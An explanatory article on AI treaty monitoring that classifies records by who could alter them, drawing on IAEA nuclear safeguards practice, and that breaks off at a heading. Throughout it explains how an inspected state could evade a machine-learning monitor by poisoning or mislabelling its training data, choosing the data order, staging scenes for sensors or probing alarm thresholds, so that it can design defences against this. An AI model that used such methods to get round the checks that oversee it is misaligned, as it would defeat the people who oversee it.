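# Separating data supplied by an inspected state from data inspectors collect themselves in AI treaty monitoring

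## Why inspectors rely on the inspected state's data, and what changes when a model learns from it

An inspectorate checks whether a state keeps an agreement it has signed. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. These checks are called safeguards. The inspectors mostly start from records that the inspected state provides, then test them against their own measurements, samples and camera images.

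Machine learning complicates this arrangement. A monitor, meaning a model that helps inspectors judge whether a state is keeping its agreement, has to learn from examples what ordinary activity looks like, and the inspected state often holds most of the examples. Inspectors check the state's records, but the monitor also learns from those records the standard it uses to check everything else. A body monitoring an agreement on AI development would face the same problem, because the companies that run data centres hold the detailed records of what happens inside them. Keeping the state's data separate from data that inspectors collect themselves partly solves this problem.

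### Who supplies what in nuclear safeguards

The legal duty comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under Article III, each party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). An agreement between that state and the IAEA sets out the details. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, after its document number.

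The operator runs a facility such as a reactor or a fuel plant, and its staff do the weighing, sampling and logging. A state authority gathers the operators' figures into a national accounting system and reports them to the IAEA, which verifies them. A declaration is the state's formal statement of what it holds or does. "The host" here means the state and its operators together, since an inspector who finds a wrong number often cannot tell which of them introduced the error. Paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153 does separate them. Its criteria for how closely to inspect a facility include the extent to which the operator is functionally independent of the state's accounting system.

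The inspected state supplies much of the paperwork. It sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the IAEA bases its own inventory on that report. The state then reports every change in stock and sends a material balance after each physical stocktake. It must keep the records that support these reports for at least five years, including calibration results for tanks and instruments and the estimates of measurement error derived from them.

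For each accounting area, the IAEA's technical conclusion is a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock recorded in the books and the stock found in a stocktake. If a plant's books show 500 kg of plutonium and the stocktake finds 498.5 kg, the MUF is 1.5 kg. Both numbers originally come from the inspected state. A state that recorded matching false figures would report a MUF of zero, so the figure is useful as evidence only after inspectors have measured some of the material themselves.

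Inspectors may examine the records, measure any of the safeguarded material, obtain duplicate samples and watch the operator calibrate instruments. If the state has agreed, they may also install their own equipment and apply seals. But their time is limited. Paragraph 80 caps routine inspection of a reactor at one sixth of a man-year, or 50 inspector-days, each year. For plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the annual cap is 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is greater, where E is the stock or annual throughput in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, ordinary kilograms). A plant with 900 kg of plutonium may therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and one with 3,600 kg up to 1,800. Because the cap only doubles when the amount of plutonium quadruples, the IAEA tends to have nothing but the host's records for more of the material in a large plant.

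The worldwide totals are also modest. According to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025, an average of about 16 per state. It collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

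### Two duties in one agreement

INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA both to be independent of the state's accounts and to rely on them. Under paragraph 7, the state maintains an accounting system and the IAEA verifies the system's findings. This verification must include "independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency". Under paragraph 31, the IAEA "shall make full use of the State's system" and avoid unnecessary duplication of the state's accounting work. These requirements are in tension, because measuring a drum that the operator has already measured is duplication.

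The drafting partly settles the matter. Paragraph 31 opens with "pursuant to paragraph 7" and governs how the IAEA verifies, so the duty to use the state's system serves the duty to verify. On that reading, a second measurement is unnecessary only if it adds nothing to verification. But the document does not define "unnecessary", and a state that wants fewer inspectors can find support elsewhere in the text. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. A state may also call for consultations if it thinks inspectors concentrate unduly on particular plants. If the IAEA wants to do more, it can cite its right to measure all the safeguarded material, to make some routine inspections without notice, and to seek a special inspection if the state's information is inadequate.

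In practice, sampling connects the two duties. Operators measure everything, and inspectors re-measure a selection and use the differences to judge how far to trust the rest. For nuclear material, a figure called the D statistic scales those differences up to the whole stock. Under Paragraph 81, the consistency of the state's reports with the IAEA's own verification is then one of the criteria for how often inspectors come. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it also gives a state that plans to cheat later a reason to keep accurate records first.

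The compromise depends on each record being a separate claim. If the operator falsifies the weight of one drum, an inspector who re-weighs that drum finds the discrepancy. An inspector who weighs a different drum is wrong about the falsified drum and the total, but the inspector's scale still works.

### What changes when a model learns from the records

An IAEA publication on artificial intelligence in the nuclear field describes machine-learning systems as learning to complete a task from large amounts of data. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes out the rule for telling a normal case from a suspicious one. The inspectorate then applies the trained program to new cases.

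In an invented example that later sections also use, State A has joined an agreement that covers data centres. It must declare what type of work each site does, such as training new AI models or serving the users of existing ones. Its operators supply 20,000 labelled site-days of power readings. A site-day is one site's power use over one day, and the label is the type of work the operators say the site did that day. The inspectorate has 600 site-days from its own sealed meters, just under 3% of the total of 20,600. The inspectorate's monitor scores how badly a day's power use fits the declared type of work. This assumes that different types of work leave different patterns in the power readings.

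Training data are the examples from which the monitor learns. Test data are examples its builders hold back to count its mistakes before they rely on it. Live data are the new readings it scores once it is in service. If State A supplies both the training data and the test data, the test loses much of its value, because a monitor that has learned a false pattern will do well on test data that contain the same pattern.

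A false record does more damage than a false drum weight once a model trains on it. One falsified site-day in the training data shifts, if only slightly, the pattern against which the monitor scores every later day at every site, including days when the inspectors' own sealed meters gave accurate readings. This is like letting the host adjust the inspector's scale. Researchers call it poisoning when someone alters training data so that a model learns something its owner did not intend.

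Host data can enter the monitor at several points, and protecting one does little to protect the others. The first is the choice of training examples. Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, describes an algorithm for reviewing surveillance video that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed and passed to the IAEA. Its developers trained it only on normal behaviour, so they did not need extensive knowledge of what anomalies would look like. This suits inspectorates, which seldom have many confirmed violations to train on. But such a method treats everything in its training set as normal, so whoever fills the set strongly influences what the software later overlooks. Shoman also reports that, on nuclear accounting data, examples of anomalous behaviour are essential for better performance, but no host can be expected to supply examples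 of its own cheating. Simulation is one substitute. An IAEA working group was already using it for spent nuclear fuel in 2021, when Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, noted that numerical simulations provided both training and test data.

The inspected state can also influence a model through the labels on its training data. A sealed meter records how much power is used but not what it is used for, so even the inspectors' own 600 site-days of readings need labels. Inspectors can either confirm on site what the machines were doing or copy the label from the operator's declaration. If they copy it, the reading is independent but the label still comes from the inspected state.

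The inspected state's data can also distort calibration, the adjustment of an instrument or a model's scores against known cases, and with it the choice of an alarm threshold. Suppose the inspectorate sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary days raise an alarm. With 20,000 days of data from State A, the threshold falls just below the 200 highest scores. Now suppose 400 of those days come from covert work labelled as innocent, and they all score higher than the ordinary days. The 200 highest scores then all belong to covert days, and the threshold falls in the middle of the covert group. About half of the later covert days of the same kind will raise no alarm, although the scoring has not changed. State A has halved the monitor's power to detect that kind of work by mislabelling 2% of the data. Setting the threshold on the inspectors' 600 days would remove this influence, but 1% of 600 is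 six days, so one odd day can move the threshold noticeably.

Finally, State A can manipulate the monitor's live inputs. If the monitor reads State A's own meters, the operators can feed it a power curve that matches the declaration, and even perfect training offers no protection. Sealed meters prevent this but don't change what the monitor learned beforehand.

### Altered, selected and mistaken records

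Host-supplied data can mislead a monitor through three different faults, and each calls for a different check.

State A might train a large model at one site for a month while its operators falsify the records by labeling each day "serving users" or by lowering the peaks in the readings. If inspectors have their own meter at the site, they can detect a changed reading by comparing it with their own for the same day, but this comparison does not reveal a false label.

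Selection is harder to catch because every record can be true, so an inspector who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. Operators who hold 60,000 site-days could choose which 20,000 to hand over. They could leave out the quiet weeks and keep the days when customers used the machines fully, so that a steady heavy load looks usual for a site that serves users. Nuclear accounting has some protection against this. Paragraph 56 of INFCIRC/153 calls for records of all changes in stock, inspectors may observe whether the operator's sampling procedures produce representative samples, and the books must add up, so a missing batch leaves a gap in the balance. Training examples don't have to add up to a known total, so an agreement on data centres would need other safeguards, such as fixing in advance which sites and dates the operators must provide records for, or letting the inspectorate draw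 the days at random.

A state can supply wrong data without meaning to deceive. A clock runs an hour slow, a clerk enters the wrong code, or a meter reads 3% low. INFCIRC/153 provides for such errors. It calls for estimates of random and systematic error, lets states correct their reports, and has the IAEA state the limits of accuracy of its conclusions. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 20,000 site-days, but the error from a meter that always reads low does not. A monitor that learned from low readings could even treat an accurate reading from a sealed meter as suspiciously high and raise an alarm against a host state that had done nothing wrong.

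Inspectors cannot tell from a single wrong label whether a clerk made a mistake or a ministry ordered the change. They can look for patterns across many labels, since errors that always favour the host, or that cluster at the most important sites, deserve more suspicion than scattered ones. An honest error calls for a correction, while a deliberately altered record may be a breach of the agreement. A misleading selection of data may break no rule unless the agreement defines a complete submission.

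### How far the IAEA uses machine learning now

The IAEA's present tools do much less than the monitor in the example. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the IAEA's report of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, mentions gains in finding and ranking relevant open-source information and in reviewing surveillance footage. It also states that AI cannot replace the IAEA's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The report warns that errors and distortions in training data can produce misleading outputs, but it treats this as a data quality problem and discusses deliberate deception separately, under disinformation and deepfakes. A host that deliberately shaped a training set would fall under both headings.

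Other uses are closer to office work. In its 2025 report to its General Conference, the IAEA described progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. It also described a document-processing system that reduces typing when declarations arrive on paper, and a chatbot for administrative tasks that runs on an offline language model.

Machine learning has advanced furthest in video review. Reviewing footage is slow, and Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, expect the growing volume of IAEA surveillance data to keep straining the agency's resources. Objects and activities vary too much between plants for a general image model to solve the problem, so Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest.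 They add a small yes-or-no classifier for each task to a vision model already trained on other images. To reduce labelling, the software picks the images most useful for a person to label and applies those labels to similar images.

Staff of the IAEA, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and its energy directorate wrote the paper, and they report a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates. So far the tool's routine roll-out has been at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The tool reduced the events for focused manual review from 700 to 11 in one six-month period, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still spots everything that matters, but its short article gives no rate of missed events, and for an inspectorate a missed event is the more serious mistake.

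These video tools give the host much less control than State A's data would. Inspectors train the Euratom tool, so the labels are theirs. The operator still influences what the model learns through what happens in front of the camera, because a model trained on one camera's footage learns that plant's habits. The IAEA's usual way of sorting its information does not show this influence. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) divides the information into what states declare, what comes from activities in the field, and everything else. Footage from an inspectorate's camera falls into the field category, although the operator decided what moved past the camera and when. In the example of State A, the operators had much more control, since they decided which days of data to hand over, what the readings were and what to call them.

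## Sorting data by who could have altered it

An inspectorate that wants to keep the host's influence out of its monitor first has to find where that influence could have entered. The IAEA's division into declared, field and other information is too coarse for this, because it describes only how a record reached the inspectors. It is more useful to label each record by who could have changed it before the inspectorate secured it.

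Securing a record means ensuring that any later change would show. This takes both a seal on the instrument's casing and a digital signature on each reading. The instrument uses a secret key to compute a short code from each reading, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the code matches the reading. If someone alters even one digit, the check fails. Here, "changing" a record also includes selecting and labelling it.

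### Five source classes

A source class is a working label for who could have changed a record. The scheme below borrows from the IAEA's practice with shared equipment, but it is not the agency's own.

| Source class | What belongs in it | Who could change it before the inspectorate secures it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspectorate instrument | Data from the inspectorate's own sealed sensor, signed at the sensor | Only someone who defeats the seal or obtains the key |
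| 2. Authenticated joint-use equipment | Data from a shared instrument, with proof of origin and time | The same, plus a partner who knows the equipment and may help to run it |
| 3. Signed host instrument | Data from the host's sensor, with a copy signed close to it | The host, at the sensor or on the short path to the signing point |
| 4. Host record | Logs, declarations, labels and unsigned readings | The host, at any time until delivery |
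| 5. Outside source | Commercial satellite images, suppliers' documents, news reports | A third party, and sometimes the host indirectly |

The host's opportunity to interfere increases with each step from the inspectorate's instrument to the host's own records. Outside sources are separate from this scale. State A cannot edit a commercial satellite image, but it may know when the satellite passes, and the company that sells the image has its own interests.

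*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories and the IAEA, describes data authentication as a cryptographic process that gives assurance that data came from the designated sensor, in the appropriate time window, and were not modified afterwards. Under its rule, data must be signed before an adversary can modify them. If State A's operators sign each day's power readings at midnight on their own server, the signature is valid, but the readings are host records because the operators had all day to edit the file.

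Modern AI chips report their own power use and activity, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use these reports to look for concealed training. They conclude that when the inspected party owns the chips, the hardware itself must prevent the owner from switching off the reporting, tampering with the values or feeding synthetic ones into the monitor. If that protection works, the chips are signed host instruments; otherwise their reports are host records, however detailed.

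Knowing who owns a device is not enough to determine who could have altered its data. Data centres already have security cameras, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider giving international inspectors access to them, but think it more likely that inspectors would install their own. Two cameras could then show the same row of machines, one supplying host records and the other inspectorate data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides can trust. The device would be joint-use equipment if each side could verify it, but the design is still a schematic.

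*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists outside sources that include satellite and aerial images, some of them infrared, social media posts, news reports and documents from companies that supply data centres. A host could shape some of these much more easily than others. A state that controls its press can influence the news, and a supplier may not want to lose a large customer.

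A host record can still be good evidence. At WAK, a small German reprocessing plant, inspectors copied events by hand from the operator's paper chart recorders on 25 tanks, and on several occasions used them to resolve discrepancies. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but falsifying several recorders consistently would have taken the operator great effort, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Inspectors should record how hard a change would have been separately from the source class, which shows only who could have made it.

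Simulated data need their own rule because a simulator has no sensor. They take the lowest class among the sources used to calibrate them, meaning the one that gave the host the most room to alter the data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector on simulated power readings for a whole data centre. It caught at least 96% of unconcealed training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers took most of the settings for training from a published model and chose the strength of the fluctuations for ordinary user traffic themselves. No host calibrated these data, so they count as an outside source plus some declared assumptions. If an inspectorate retuned the simulator to match State A's 20,000 site-days, the output would look more realistic but would count as a host record.

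### What to write down for each record

An inspector who doubts a class label years later needs to know at least the sensor, the time, the custody (everyone who held the data or sample in between), the signature, who chose the sample and who labelled it.

The sensor's entry should name its owner and whoever maintains it, since a technician who can legitimately open the casing could also change what is inside. Chew, Nakajima and colleagues report that the IAEA, the state's safeguards office or the operator will own and maintain the safeguards systems at J-MOX, a Japanese fuel plant under construction next to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, depending on the system. A single label for the whole plant would hide those differences.

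Inspectors need to record whose clock supplied each timestamp. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) points out that a digital signature relies on a local clock, which an adversary may have set. The paper adds a ledger that preserves the order in which objects were published. Such a ledger can show that the inspectorate held a reading before the operator filed a declaration about the same day, though it can't prove when the reading was taken.

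Custody of samples can change while the tanks and sampling equipment stay the same. Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory for inspectors' samples, and *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes an arrangement to analyse them in the operator's laboratory if that one is unavailable. The plan is practical because the plant produces too many samples to ship elsewhere. But unless inspectors controlled the analysis in the operator's laboratory, its results would belong in a lower class than those from the on-site laboratory.

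The entry for one of the 600 site-days from State A might list the inspectorate's own meter, maintained by inspectors; the meter's clock, checked at their last visit; a direct link to the inspectorate's server; a signature made at the meter; a date the inspectorate drew at random; and a label copied from the operator's declaration. The first five items indicate an inspectorate instrument, and the last indicates a host record. It makes sense to class the reading and the label separately, because the label matters if a monitor learns from the example but not if inspectors only use the reading to check State A's own meter.

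### Binding the data to the model

Careful labels help only if the inspectorate can show which data a monitor was trained on. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Any change to the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft use hashes in a system called VAMP. Whoever creates a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a file that describes the data and holds hashes of the examples and their labels. The training software and the finished model also get manifests, and the model's manifest points to those of the datasets used to produce it. Large datasets can have one hash per block, so that a checker can verify them piece by piece. An inspectorate could add the source class and the facts supporting it to the dataset's manifest.

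The pointers are most useful when some of the data proves false. If inspectors discover in the third year that one site falsified 300 site-days, they can follow the pointers from those records to every version of the monitor that learned from them, then retrain the monitor without those records. If the manifests also cover the data behind each alarm threshold, inspectors can find the affected thresholds the same way. Without manifests, they would have to guess what was affected or discard everything.

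A manifest should also specify the order of the data. Most models learn from small batches in sequence, and *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) shows that an attacker can damage a model or plant a hidden trigger in it just by choosing the order of clean examples. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a hash tree that covers this order. The trainer hashes the data, the order of use and the settings, combines the hashes in stages into a single one, and signs it. A checker can then repeat the procedure.

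That scheme treats training as exactly repeatable, which it often isn't. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that small variations in hardware prevent two runs from ending with identical weights, the numbers a model learns, so they accept a rerun that ends close enough. The checker starts from a saved copy of the model, W₀, and retrains it on the same data to get Ŵ₁, which should be close to W₁, the next saved copy the trainer reports. The error is the distance between Ŵ₁ and W₁, divided by the average distance the two runs moved from W₀. The checker compares this error with a tolerance set in advance. For example, if both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%.

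Rerunning all of the training would take too much computation for the largest AI models, so Choi and colleagues rerun only a sample and use less demanding statistical tests for the rest. Their tests add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, but they concede that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. An inspectorate's monitor is much easier to check, because a model trained on 20,600 site-days would probably be small enough to retrain completely from the manifest.

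The link between data and weights has been weak for larger models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current approaches had no efficient way to bind statements about training data to the resulting model. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to fill that gap with software that keeps a signed, append-only record of every update during training. Each entry holds a fingerprint of the data batch and of the model before and after the update. The software replays randomly chosen updates to check whether they give the recorded result. If it replayed each update with an independent 1% probability, a single false update would escape detection 99% of the time, but 300 false updates would all escape only about 5% of the time. On a model with 2 billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use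 by at most 11%. It assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy the deliberately scrambled program that signs the record, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption.

The inspectorate would normally train the monitoring model itself, so it has less need than a regulator of AI companies for proof that the trainer was honest. It is more concerned about a bribed employee, a careless contractor, or a host that later disputes an alarm and asks what data the model was trained on. Separate signing keys matter as much here as mathematical proofs. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that produces signed inventories of a model and its training data, signs everything with one key pair that the platform manages. In an inspectorate, that would allow one compromised account to replace a dataset and sign the replacement.

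### What a signature leaves open

Manifests and signatures protect a record from the moment of signing, but they don't show what happened to it before then. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about proofs of training, calling verification "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". If State A's 20,000 site-days include 400 false labels, a perfect manifest proves only that the monitor was trained on that data, including the false labels.

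An inspected state can also mislead a sensor that belongs to the inspectorate. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary with a state's resources, who knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys. Such an adversary might place a radiation source or shielding near the sample without touching the electronics. The sensor would then produce an accurate, correctly signed measurement of a staged scene.

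In a less sinister case at WAK, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so undissolved fuel particles, which may have held some plutonium, went unmeasured. Even a perfect analysis with a valid signature would have omitted any plutonium in those particles. Similarly, a data centre operator could power some machines through a cable that the sealed meter doesn't cover. A signature would not reveal this, but tracing the cables during a visit or comparing the meter's readings with the electricity supplier's bills might.

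### Measurements that depend on the host

A measurement has a hidden dependence if it looks independent but depends on something the host supplied. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, offers an unusually clear example.

Inspectors there need to know how much plutonium leaves in the waste. For several kinds of waste, they count neutrons from curium-244, another element in spent fuel, and convert the result with the formula

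plutonium mass = curium mass × (plutonium ÷ curium).

If the neutron count corresponds to 2 milligrams of curium, and the waste holds 300 grams of plutonium for each gram of curium, there are 0.6 grams of plutonium. If someone supplies a ratio of 150, the answer falls to 0.3 grams, although the detector worked perfectly and nobody touched its data. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

According to Ehinger and Johnson, the system that measures crates of low-activity waste uses ratios that the operator provides based on which building the waste came from. The plant established these ratios during its trial operation with real fuel. Two other systems, one for the chopped metal tubes left after the fuel has dissolved and one for canisters of waste set in glass, use ratios from the on-site laboratory. All three systems are joint-use and count neutrons, so an inventory that lists only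 the detectors would put them in the same class. But the crate system's plutonium figures count only as a host record.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority states that the IAEA and Japan have operated the laboratory jointly since 2005, so its ratios belong with data from authenticated joint-use equipment, not with data from the inspectorate's own instruments. The system for the metal tubes assumes that the ratio in the leftover solids matches the ratio in the dissolved fuel, which experts were still debating for the older plant at Tokai. Neither side controls that scientific uncertainty, so labeling it as host influence would be a mistake.

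Ehinger and Johnson report no case of the operator supplying false ratios, and they describe all three systems as only semi-quantitative. Low-activity waste may hold too little plutonium to justify a better method. But a monitor that learned from the crate figures as if inspectors had measured them independently would learn the operator's ratios along with the neutron counts.

Inspectors limit this kind of dependence in other measurements at Rokkasho. The system that measures canisters of finished plutonium-uranium powder starts from the operator's figures for the mix of isotopes (the variants of each element), but three gamma-ray detectors check that mix on the spot. The system for temporary storage also starts from the operator's figures, which inspectors later compare with samples from the solution that fed the process. For some waste drums, inspectors use a gamma-ray method that needs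 no isotope figures from the operator. That method is used only for drums free of fission products, the highly radioactive remains of split atoms, so it can't readily replace the crate system.

Calibration can create the same dependence. Of the hundreds of tanks at Rokkasho, the IAEA judged a little under 100 relevant to safeguards. For the most important ones, inspectors fully inspected three calibration runs, and for the next group they witnessed at least one run and recorded their own data. For the least important, they derived their own equations from the operator's calibration data, so those equations still depended on the host. This was a reasonable use of limited time, as long as those tanks are labeled as relying on the operator's data.

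Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one AI chip. In his set-up, the inspectorate owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (a chip sitting idle, reading users' prompts or writing replies). It then caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared work on the test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds. But the method still depends on the operator, who controls the chip while the inspectorate makes the reference recordings.

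Kimpson tested what happens if training gets into the reference. His alarm threshold was the score that 5% of a set of 340 five-second recordings exceeded. When he added 18 recordings of training, about 5% of the new total, detection of the best-hidden training run fell to zero. State A's mislabelled days would raise its monitor's threshold in the same way. Inspectors would see no increase in false alarms to warn them, because a higher threshold produces fewer alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on undisguised training did not expose the problem either, since it still flagged more than 99% of those recordings. Leaving a type of permitted work out of the reference had the opposite effect. When idle time was missing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which inspectors would notice.

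He therefore advises inspectors to witness the reference recordings, spread them over several sessions and test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles permitted work. His evidence comes from one chip running one small model. He contaminated the reference with training from his own runs, and a determined state could presumably contaminate it more effectively.

An inspectorate could avoid relying on the host's reference by recording known work on its own chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on labelled recordings and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models the classifier had not been trained on. When Kimpson applied two of their published classifiers to his recordings, one labelled all the prompt-reading as training and the other missed the best-hidden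 training run. A reference free of the host's influence may therefore fit the host's machines badly, and the inspectorate has to weigh the errors from a poor fit against those the host could introduce by influencing the reference.

A host can still influence the evidence when inspectors rerun its workloads. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists rerunning declared workloads among its verification methods. If the host supplies the program and its inputs, the rerun shows that they produce the declared output, but inspectors need separate evidence that the machines ran that program on the day in question. Similarly, a host that chooses the inspection sites and dates can control what a sealed meter measures, even though the reading is accurate.

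Inspectors can find hidden dependences by listing every input used to turn a raw signal into the figure the monitor uses, noting who supplied each one, and calculating how much the figure would change if that input were wrong by a plausible amount. The figure then takes the lowest class among the inputs that would change it significantly. If inspectors later verify the lowest-class input themselves, they can raise the figure's class.

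### Six records from State A

The table uses the scheme to classify six records that an inspectorate might hold for State A. The last column gives the class that applies if the monitor learns from the record.

| Record | Class of the reading or image | What else it rests on | Class for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-meter site-day, with the work confirmed by inspectors on site | Inspectorate instrument | The inspectors' own observation | Inspectorate instrument |
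| Sealed-meter site-day, with the label copied from the declaration | Inspectorate instrument | The operator's label | Host record |
| Day of traffic data from a jointly verified network tap | Joint-use equipment | A cable plan that inspectors have checked | Joint-use equipment |
| Chip power readings, signed inside tamper-resistant hardware | Signed host instrument | A reference recorded while inspectors watched | Signed host instrument |
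| One of the 20,000 site-days from the operators | Host record | The operators' choice of days and labels | Host record |
| Infrared satellite image, on a date that the inspectorate chose | Outside source | The seller's processing | Outside source |

The first two rows could come from the same meter on consecutive days. If inspectors were on site for a quarter of the 600 sealed-meter days and copied the operators' labels for the rest, State A's monitor would have 150 fully independent labeled examples of the types of work. The other 450 readings would still be useful for checking the operators' meters, or for any method that needs no labels. Inspectors could also move those readings to a higher class later by confirming the labels with evidence that the operators did not supply.

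## Using instruments shared with the inspected party

Data from an authenticated shared instrument should rank just below data from an instrument that inspectors own outright, but only if both sides follow rules about who may open the casing, who signs the data and who sees them first. The IAEA has worked out such rules with plant operators, national authorities and Euratom, and some arrangements worked much better than others.

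### Why inspectorates share equipment

In a modern plutonium plant, material moves through shielded cells and automated lines, so inspectors cannot weigh it directly and their instruments have to be part of the plant. These instruments are expensive, and the operator usually needs similar ones to run the process. In November 2009, Tolk and Zendel called sharing instruments with the operator the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its efficiency and effectiveness goals in such plants.

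The reasons for sharing instruments are mostly practical. Sharing spreads the cost of buying and maintaining equipment, reduces the burden of inspection on operators, and lowers the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. It can also give inspectors data that they could not obtain with separate instruments. A plant may also have no room to duplicate some equipment. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) gives cranes and weighing scales as examples.

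Crane data matter most once spent fuel has been measured for the last time. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) studies the Swedish design for an encapsulation plant, where inspectors get a final measurement of each spent fuel assembly before it is packed into a canister and buried. The operator's hoists and transport vehicles could record the mass and direction of each load, so inspectors who received those data could follow the fuel from that measurement to the canister. Finch and colleagues expect operators to have little objection, because masses and movements are unlikely to be commercially sensitive, and this makes the plant one of the easier cases for sharing.

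The same equipment can also help a host that wants to cheat. Suppose a shared scanner cannot detect less than 1 gram of plutonium in a waste drum. An operator who knows this limit can hide just under a gram in each drum. Tolk and Zendel list the host's knowledge of the equipment among the drawbacks of sharing it, along with the host's direct access to data. They add that outsiders may doubt conclusions that rest on shared instruments, and that the cost of authenticating an instrument may cancel the savings from sharing it.

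### The IAEA's rules for joint use

The IAEA adopted a policy paper on joint use in April 2006, and Tolk and Zendel set out the requirements three years later. The first is that the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve every joint-use arrangement. The IAEA should also take part early in the design of the plant and the instrument, because its needs are much harder to meet once the equipment exists.

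The next step is a vulnerability analysis, a study of how someone might tamper with the system. The IAEA already requires one before it authorises any instrument. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), either the agency's own experts or an outside party can do it. A shared instrument needs a second analysis of the system as the partners will use it, because an instrument that is secure in an inspector's suitcase may not be secure in a room that the operator's staff enter every day.

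The equipment then goes inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a casing that shows whether anyone has opened it. The enclosure must cover the sensor, the electronics, the stored keys and any cable that carries unsigned data. The partner may open it only when IAEA staff are present, even if the instrument fails during a production run. The IAEA must also approve and install every software update.

Long cables are expensive to protect against tampering. In one system that Tolk and colleagues describe, the cables between the sensors and the electronics had no tamper-indicating conduit (protective piping), and nobody noticed until the plant was built. Workers had to add several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors then had to check the conduit and the seals. Some tamper-indicating surfaces are so hard to reach that an inspector may need scaffolding and an escort to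 inspect them.

Signing the data close to the sensor avoids much of this work, because signed readings can travel through ordinary cables. In at least one installation, the signed data pass over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. Readings the IAEA wants to keep confidential must also be encrypted, because Tolk and Zendel treat anything that leaves an enclosure unencrypted as already shared.

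#### The assumed adversary

The rules assume that the adversary is the operator with the support of its own state. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat". This adversary knows the design thoroughly and can probably obtain a copy of the instrument to practise on. If it damages a casing while breaking in, it can make an exact replica. It may also know of unpublished software flaws. It has plenty of time, and it can reach every cable outside the sealed enclosures.

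The inspected party can also learn from signals that carry no measurements. Electromagnetic emissions may reveal when an instrument takes a reading. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, an adversary who sees the switching signal can test how much movement triggers the sensor. Tolk and Zendel therefore require the equipment to disguise that signal. A monitor that reported its alarms to the host as they occurred would have the same weakness, because the operators could vary their activity slightly each day until they found the alarm threshold.

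#### Declarations come first

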